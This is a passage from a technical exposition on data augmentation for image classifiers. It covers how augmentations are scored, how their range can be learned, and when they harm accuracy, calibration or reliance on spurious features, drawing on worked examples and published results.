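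A similar effect may explain why flips and crops helped in the experiment with rotated pictures, although the randomness they add to the gradients is another possible cause. But shrinkage does not always help. If the labels in the example above had no noise, there would be almost nothing for it to remove.

The generic regularising effect of augmentation requires variation between copies of the same image. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) transformed each CIFAR-10 training image once and trained on the fixed results. Almost every transformation gave lower accuracy than the unmodified images, and the small gains from some crops were within the margin of error. With only one version of each image, the loss has no variance to penalise.

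### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also looked for measurements that would predict an augmentation's value. They proposed two. Affinity measures how far the augmentation moves images away from what an ordinarily trained model $m$ can recognise. If $A(m, D)$ is the model's accuracy on a dataset $D$, and $D'_{\text{val}}$ is the validation set after one random transformation of each image, then

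$$\text{affinity} = A(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - A(m, D_{\text{val}}).$$

Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, on the reasoning that more varied data are harder to fit.

Affinity depends on the model as well as the data. In a toy problem with two classes, shifting the data parallel to the decision boundary left affinity unchanged, even though the distribution moved. If a model is invariant to an augmentation by design, the augmentation has zero affinity and does not change the training loss. Zero affinity alone does not show that an augmentation is useless, since new real photographs would also have an affinity near zero.

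Across 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, neither affinity nor diversity predicted accuracy by itself. For example, a model trained without augmentation lost more than 15 points of accuracy when half of the images were rotated by 45 degrees, but training with these rotations raised test accuracy by more than 2 points. The two measurements predicted accuracy better together. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity gave better accuracy, and among those with similar affinity, higher diversity was generally better.

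This account describes augmentations better than it predicts how much they will help. Measuring diversity takes a full training run, and by then one could measure test accuracy directly. Diversity also rises when an augmentation destroys information. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that a search that only maximised the training loss would end up erasing the images. An augmentation's effect also depends on when it is applied. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training left accuracy above the baseline.

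*DivAug* (2021) measured diversity by variance instead of training loss, which is closer to the variance penalty. Accuracy gains generally increased with this measure, but affinity tended to fall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) still lists affinity and diversity among the most important metrics, but defines affinity as a ratio of accuracies instead of a difference.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021) that there is sometimes no basis for the related assumption that artefacts from methods such as mixup and CutMix are bad for training. The 45-degree rotations also support this conclusion, since they raised accuracy despite their low affinity.

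### Kernel alignment

Dao and colleagues proposed a test that needs no training. It uses the averaged features $\psi(x)$ from their theory and asks whether examples of the same class have similar averaged features. Let $\bar K_{ij} = \psi(x_i)^\top\psi(x_j)$, and let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if examples $i$ and $j$ have the same label and 0 otherwise. The alignment is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}Y_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j}Y_{ij}^2}}.$$

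If the alignment is higher than with the original features, the transformation is likely to help.

In a dataset of four examples, one class contains $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the other contains $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. With the coordinates as features, the alignment is 0.50. The second coordinate is irrelevant to the class, and randomly flipping its sign averages it to zero and raises the alignment to 0.71. Randomly flipping the sign of the first coordinate instead lowers the alignment to 0.

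Dao and colleagues tested rotation, blur, flips, brightness and contrast on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that higher alignment tended to go with higher accuracy. On MNIST, comparing alignments correctly led to choosing rotations and rejecting flips. But alignment doesn't measure the variance penalty, so an augmentation can leave alignment unchanged and still have an effect. For example, if the features are the raw inputs, adding zero-mean noise doesn't change the average features, and so doesn't change the alignment, but it still acts as a ridge penalty.

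### Learning the range from data

Instead of scoring transformations in advance, one can learn their range during training. Augerino, the method that Benton and colleagues introduced, treats the largest rotation angle $\alpha$ as another parameter. It draws $\varepsilon$ uniformly between −1 and 1, rotates the image by $\varepsilon\alpha$, and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\ell(f_\theta(R_{\varepsilon\alpha}x_i), y_i)\big] - \lambda\alpha^2$$

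over both $\theta$ and $\alpha$, where $R_{\varepsilon\alpha}$ is the rotation. Without the last term, the training loss gives almost no reason to widen the range, because invariance is a constraint and does not improve the fit. As long as the rotations preserve the label, the loss is nearly flat in $\alpha$, and the small reward $\lambda\alpha^2$ widens the range. Once the rotations start to change labels, the loss rises steeply and the widening stops.

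In a test with two video game characters, each label gave the character and whether it was upright or upside down. The images were tilted by up to 45 degrees from either position, and Augerino learned a rotation range of roughly that size. When the label was the rotation angle of a face, the range shrank to 0.003 radians, about 0.2 degrees.

The learned range shows which transformations the data permit, but not whether they help. If the model ignored a pixel, adding noise to it would not change the loss, so the reward would widen the noise range indefinitely. On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% when it averaged predictions over four copies of each image in training, compared with 92.6% for standard augmentation. With one copy it reached 92.2%, so its lead may come more from the averaging than from the learned range.

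The form of the reward also matters. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) presents a similar method that found the correct angle with its own regulariser but not with Augerino's. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out that Augerino learns one range for all inputs, although different classes may need different ranges.

Immer and colleagues choose the augmentation range that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights the model might have had. Suppose a training set contains a photograph and its mirror image, each with one of two possible labels. If the labels agree, a random function gets both right with probability 1/4, while a random flip-invariant function, which must give both images the same label, does so with probability 1/2. If the labels differ, the flip-invariant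 function cannot get both right. The marginal likelihood therefore favours an invariance when the data support it, and this method needs no validation set.

Computing it for a deep network requires approximations, but the method beat Augerino in almost every test. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it reached 92.0% accuracy, against 87.7% for Augerino and 85.2% with no learned invariance. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, it sometimes learned to ignore shifts instead of the intended changes of scale, but average accuracy still rose from 66.1% to 76.0%.

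### Searched and random policies

If the exact transformations mattered a great deal, an extensive search should beat a random choice. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searched for the policy with the highest validation accuracy. A policy has many pairs of operations, each with its own probability and strength, which gives about $10^{32}$ candidates. RandAugment reduced the candidates to about a hundred by choosing operations at random and tuning only two numbers, how many to apply and how strongly.

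Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed the search altogether. Their method applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Policy | Search cost relative to training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | None | 97.5 | 82.2 | 98.7 | 77.2 |
| AutoAugment | 40–800 times | 98.0 | 82.9 | 98.9 | 77.6 |
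| RandAugment | 4–80 times | 98.0 | 83.3 | 99.0 | 77.6 |
| TrivialAugment | None | 98.2 | 84.3 | 98.9 | 78.1 |

TrivialAugment's lead on CIFAR-100 comes partly from allowing stronger distortions. It scored 83.5% with RandAugment's ranges of distortion strength. Müller and Hutter also tried all 90 RandAugment settings for a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The best setting reached 96.4%, and TrivialAugment reached 96.6% in a single training run.

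On these benchmarks, then, the invariances do not need to be chosen precisely, but the random methods still draw from a list of operations that people selected because they suit photographs. Dropping four of the fourteen operations at random lowered accuracy only slightly. Adding blur, smoothing and both kinds of flip to a similar list lowered accuracy on a smaller set of house numbers from 98.0% to 97.6%, erasing almost half of the gain over standard augmentation. Mirrored and upside-down digits are a likely cause. The best strength also depended on the task. Always using the maximum strength helped slightly on house numbers, which usually stay readable when their colours change, but hurt accuracy on CIFAR-100.

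Random choice works less well elsewhere. Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment needed tuning for object detection. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, RandAugment did worse than standard training on two of Cho and Chunara's five benchmarks. Zeroing features at random made no visible difference in the simulation by Mallory and colleagues.

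## When augmentation does harm

### Transformations that change the label

Mirrored and upside-down digits probably lowered accuracy on the house numbers because some of them no longer matched their labels. Suppose 6s and 9s are equally common, and the program turns each training digit upside down with probability one half. A picture that looks like a 9 is then equally likely to be an untouched 9 or an inverted 6. Under the log loss, the best prediction is 50% for each label, so the model can do no better than chance at telling the two digits apart, however many examples it trains on. If the program inverts only one digit in ten, the best prediction for the same picture is 90% for "9". The model still picks the right digit, so rare label changes may lower its confidence without lowering its accuracy.

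Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. If a transformation changes the true label of some copies, a model that fits the original label on every copy must misclassify those copies. This lowers accuracy on ordinary test images only if some of them resemble the mislabelled copies. For example, an inverted 6 looks like an ordinary 9, but an upside-down cat does not look like a member of another class.

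Colour changes cause the same problem when colour defines the class, as it does for lemons and limes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) found that colour distortion on ImageNet often increased confusion between classes with distinct colours or textures.

Self-supervised learning uses no labels, but augmentation can still make the network lose information that a later task needs. If two views of a photograph have different random colours, a representation that records colour will differ between them. The loss penalises this difference, so training tends to remove colour from the representation. That does little harm if the later task is to tell cars from lorries, but a lot if it is to tell red cars from yellow ones. Tete Xiao and colleagues described this problem in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive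 Learning* (2020). Their network has several output spaces, each invariant to all but one of the augmentations, so one of them can keep the colour. The modified DINOv2 training described earlier also reduces the pressure to discard colour, because all views of an image share the same colour changes.

Augmentation during supervised pre-training can cause a similar loss. Balestriero and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, froze its features and fitted a linear classifier to them for the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Using random crops during the ImageNet training cut accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme case picked from 10,000 classes, but ImageNet accuracy would not have revealed it.

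### Accuracy on individual classes

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero and colleagues varied the smallest share of an ImageNet photograph that a random crop could keep, from 100% down to the usual 8%, and trained 20 networks at each setting. Stronger cropping improved average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

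The same crop may preserve the label for some classes but not for others. When already trained networks were tested on cropped images, average accuracy held up until less than about 30% of the image remained. Some classes needed only 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. A single cropping rule therefore gives some classes many more usable training images than others.

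This cannot be the whole explanation, because weight decay, which does not transform images, also lowered accuracy on some classes. Any regulariser adds some bias to reduce variance, and that bias may affect some classes more than others.

The number of harmed classes depends on the network. For 26 of the 1,000 classes with a ResNet-50, a statistical test rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that cropping had improved accuracy. The count was 7 with a small vision transformer and zero with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) tested random crops on other datasets and also found a similar bias in residual networks, while a vision transformer behaved differently. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that strong cropping harmed a similar set of ImageNet classes in a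 vision transformer as in a ResNet-50.

Part of the reported harm comes from how ImageNet predictions are scored. Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several objects or two labels fit equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the predictions with newer annotations, in which people had marked every acceptable label. The number of classes that lost more than 4 percentage points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. The 50 classes with the largest losses under the official labels lost an average of 1 point instead of 5. Accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping once all acceptable labels counted.

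Even 37 may be too high. Kirichenko and colleagues define a class's accuracy loss as its best accuracy at any cropping strength minus its accuracy at the strongest. This difference cannot be negative, so random variation inflates it. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a loss of 4 percentage points amounts to two images.

### Overlap between classes

Kirichenko and colleagues trace the remaining harm to crops that make different classes look alike. A small crop of a car photo may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". ImageNet also has a class for wheels, so the network trains on similar pictures with different labels. It then misclassifies some wheels as cars, and accuracy on the wheel class falls.

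They sorted the confusions among the most affected classes into four types:

- About 53% were between closely related objects, such as frying pans and woks.
- About 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards. A crop can cut out the gown and leave only the cap.
- About 16% were between classes that mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Here stronger cropping only changes which of two acceptable answers the network prefers.
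- About 10% were between unrelated objects that share simple visual features, such as bath towels and pillows.

Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that it harmed, but accuracy on those classes still fell as they cropped the other classes more strongly. They concluded that the regularising effect of cropping spreads to classes that are never cropped.

The overlap mechanism gives a more specific explanation, which is that cropping can make photographs with different labels look alike. Suppose 100 training crops show a wheel filling the frame, 60 from wheel photographs and 40 from car photographs. The best prediction for such a picture is a 60% probability of "wheel". If the program stops cropping wheel photographs, they may provide only 30 such pictures, because many of them also show part of the car. The probability of "wheel" then drops to 30 out of 70, or 43%, and the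 network predicts "car". If the program instead crops car photographs less tightly, so that they provide only 10 such pictures, the probability of "wheel" rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore changed the augmentation of the class that attracts the wrong answers. They selected the 50 classes to which the network wrongly assigned many more images under strong cropping. For each, they chose the strength that gave the fewest total mistakes, counting both images wrongly assigned to the class and images of the class that the network missed. All other classes kept the strongest cropping. Accuracies on ImageNet were:

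| Cropping | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 confusing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjusted policy recovered almost half of the accuracy difference between strong and mild cropping on the harmed classes, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. These results may be slightly optimistic, because the same validation images were used to guide the policy and to test it. Removing the crops from the harmed classes made accuracy on those classes much worse, which fits the overlap explanation. But those classes also lost the ordinary benefits of augmentation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap.

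Augmentations other than cropping can also harm particular classes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that mixup could increase confusion between related classes on CIFAR-100, and *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that combine images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method, based on a two-player game, that reduced how much augmentation widened the range of accuracies across classes on five datasets. A narrower range is not always an improvement, because it can come from lower accuracy on the best classes.

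### When correct labels raise the error

Augmentation can increase test error even when every transformed copy has the correct label and there is no noise. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear models that fit their training data exactly with the smallest possible weights.

Suppose there are three input directions and the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$. The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with label 1. The smallest-norm fit gets the third weight right and sets the other two to zero, because the training data contain no information about them. From here on we can ignore the third direction. In the other two, the true weights are $(1, 0)$ and the fit is $(0, 0)$.

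Let the test inputs have variance 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, with no correlation. The test error of weights $(w_1, w_2)$ is then

$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + 10\,w_2^2,$$

so the fit without augmentation has an error of 1.

Now add a transformed copy of the training example, $(1, 1, 0)$. Its correct label is also 1, so the transformation preserves the label. The model must now satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and the smallest weights that do so are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The error becomes

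$$\tfrac14 + 10 \times \tfrac14 = 2.75.$$

The new example improved the first weight but made the second one worse, because it determines only the sum of the two weights and the smallest-norm rule splits that sum equally. Test inputs vary much more in the second direction, so the change in the second weight raises the test error by more than the change in the first lowers it. With these true weights, augmentation does harm whenever the variance in the second direction is more than three times the variance in the first.

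Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the general case. Let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the augmented data reveal and the original data do not, let $u$ be the part that stays hidden, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the test inputs. Then

$$\text{error without augmentation} - \text{error with augmentation} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,u^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term, the benefit of the new information, is never negative. The second can be negative when the test covariance links the revealed part to the hidden part. In the example, $v = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $u = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5. They add to −1.75, the difference between 1 and 2.75.

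The formula also implies that augmentation cannot raise the error if the test inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the original and transformed examples together determine every weight. The earlier regression in which augmentation cut the excess risk by two-thirds met both conditions. A single extra example also cannot raise the error if it points along one of the principal directions of the test covariance. For instance, adding $(1, 0)$ with label 1 would bring the error to zero, and adding $(0, 1)$ with label 0 would leave it unchanged.

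### Robust self-training

The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues analyse, robust self-training, uses additional inputs without labels:

1. Train a standard model on the original examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on the labelled examples, the unlabelled inputs with their predicted labels, and transformed copies of both.

In the linear example, step 3 looks for weights that fit the transformed copy and otherwise stay close to the standard model's predictions on typical inputs. The standard weights were $(0, 0)$, so this means minimising

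$$w_1^2 + 10\,w_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The solution is $(\tfrac{10}{11}, \tfrac{1}{11})$, with an error of $\tfrac{1}{11}$, or about 0.09. The unlabelled inputs supply the missing information that inputs vary much more in the second direction, so a weight there changes predictions more. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher error on ordinary inputs than the standard model.

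They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. The unlabelled data were 500,000 small photographs from another collection:

| Training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost, but standard training with the same unlabelled photographs was still 4.6 points better on clean images. The gap between adversarial and standard training shrank as the labelled training set grew, which suggests that it comes at least partly from limited data. Random rotations and shifts instead raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%.

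### Spurious features

A spurious feature, such as the web behind a spider, predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *ModelDiff* that standard augmentation can make networks rely more on such features. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained with and without random crops and flips on 17 groups of animals from ImageNet. To estimate how much each training image affected each test prediction, they trained many networks on random subsets of the data. They then looked for groups of test images on which the two kinds of network depended on different training images. One group showed spiders on webs, and another showed salamanders with yellow spots.

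Shah and colleagues added these features to other images to check whether the networks were using them. A faint web pattern raised average confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points in networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point in those trained without it. Yellow dots raised average confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without. Random crops are a plausible cause, since a crop may contain plenty of web and little spider, and cropping also increases reliance on texture. The networks trained with augmentation were still more accurate overall, at 89% against 81%, so a test on similar photographs would not have exposed the problem.

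Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether augmentation damages the features a network learns or only how the network combines them. After training, they refitted the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group, such as water birds on land and water birds on water. They then measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, which shows how much useful information the features contain.

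Some augmentations damaged the features. On satellite photographs, worst-group accuracy was 42% without augmentation and 30% with mixup, perhaps because overlapping two detailed photographs makes them too hard to interpret. Erasing random rectangles lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a rectangle can easily cover the whole bird but seldom covers the whole background, so the network learns to rely more on the background. Their direct evidence for this is weak, because the background was only slightly easier to read from the network's features with erasing (91.8%) than without (91.4%), a difference within the margin of error.

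AugMix gave the best result on all four image datasets, so augmentation need not favour spurious features. The effect depends on which features a transformation disrupts. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, for example, augmentation weakened a spurious feature, the shifted row of pixels.

### Distorted uncertainty

Augmentation can also distort a model's confidence. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, analyse this for Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many possible settings of the weights. Each setting counts in proportion to its prior probability $p(\theta)$, multiplied by the probability that it gives to the training labels. With $K$ transformations $T_1, \dots, T_K$ and the log loss $\ell$, the usual training procedure replaces this product with

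$$p(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\frac1K\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(f_\theta(T_j x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big).$$

The factor $1/K$ appears because the procedure averages the loss over the copies, so each copy counts as only $1/K$ of an observation.

Suppose a two-class model starts with no preference, so that every probability of "cat" between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One photograph labelled "cat" raises the average probability to $2/3$. If there are four transformed copies of the photograph, and the model's predictions on them are independent, each copy counts as a quarter of an observation. The average probability of "cat" on each copy is then only $1.25/2.25$, or 56%. The model is therefore underconfident on its training images, even though their labels are clear.

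One correction, called tempering, raises the likelihood to a higher power. Raising it to the power $K$ makes each copy a full observation and restores the probability of $2/3$. But if the four copies are identical, this counts one label four times and gives $5/6$, which is too high. Real transformations fall between these two cases, so the right amount of tempering depends on how strongly the predictions on different copies are related.

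Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative in which the model assumes from the start that training images have clear labels. On CIFAR-10, the standard method needed very strong tempering to reach its best accuracy, while the alternative was about equally accurate with or without it. They also cite earlier work in which tempering did not help Bayesian networks trained without augmentation. Their analysis depends on the balance between the prior and the data, so it does not show that ordinary networks become underconfident in the same way.

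### Treating original and transformed examples alike

Standard augmentation treats a transformed copy the same as an original example. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, show that this can increase the number of examples a learner needs. They assume that the transformations preserve every label and ask whether the available classifiers can fit both the original and the transformed data.

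Augmentation can do harm when no available classifier fits both the original and the transformed examples. Suppose there are $2d$ photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. The only two available classifiers use the background alone. One labels birds on water as water birds and birds on land as land birds, and the other does the reverse. Without augmentation, a single labelled photograph is enough to identify the correct classifier. With augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds, so each classifier is correct on half of the copies and the training data cannot distinguish between them. Learning with augmentation then requires a number of examples that grows in proportion to $d$.

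A learner that knows which photographs are originals can still choose correctly. Shao and colleagues prove that a learner needs this information to reach the best possible accuracy when its classifiers cannot fit all the transformed data. The harm in the example depends on a very restricted model. A classifier that could recognise birds by shape would fit both kinds of photograph and would still work when the background changes, whereas the classifier chosen without augmentation would fail on every water bird on land.

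If some available classifier fits both the original and the transformed data, augmentation reduces the number of examples needed in the worst case, but it may still need more than the best method. Suppose the inputs are the nonzero integers from $-2d$ to $2d$, and the label does not depend on the sign. Each available classifier gives label 1 to exactly $d$ of the positive numbers and label 0 to everything else. Since one of these classifiers fits the transformed data and they all give negative numbers label 0, every positive number in the data must have label 0 too. A method that checks the sign-flipped version of each test input can therefore predict the correct label without any training examples. Augmentation only adds negative copies with label 0, which every classifier already gets right. The learner must still choose a classifier that gives label 1 to $d$ positive numbers, and it needs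 a number of examples proportional to $d$ to avoid choosing one that gives label 1 to numbers that occur in the data.

### Finishing on clean data

One simple way to treat original images differently from augmented ones is to end training on the originals. In *WeMix* (2020), Yi Xu and colleagues trained on a mixture of both and then fine-tuned on the originals alone, which improved accuracy on CIFAR. This agrees with the earlier finding that turning images upside down did no harm when the augmentation stopped after the first third of training.

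Whether this remedy works depends on the cause of the harm. It should help with the inverted digits, because every 6 and 9 in the last part of training has the correct label. It does nothing for the linear example of Raghunathan and colleagues, where the augmented weights already fit the original example exactly, so the gradient on clean data is zero and the weights stay at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Weight decay would slowly move them back to $(0, 0)$, which would undo the harm but also lose the information about the first weight gained from the transformed copy.

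Fine-tuning on clean data also cannot correct a spurious feature that predicts the label equally well in the original images, such as the web behind a spider. Izmailov and colleagues got much better results by refitting only the last layer on balanced data, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 69% to 91% for an ordinarily trained network. This method requires examples in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, so someone has to identify that feature first. For class-level harm, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' mistakes class by class. This requires an extra training run, but not advance knowledge of which classes augmentation will harm.
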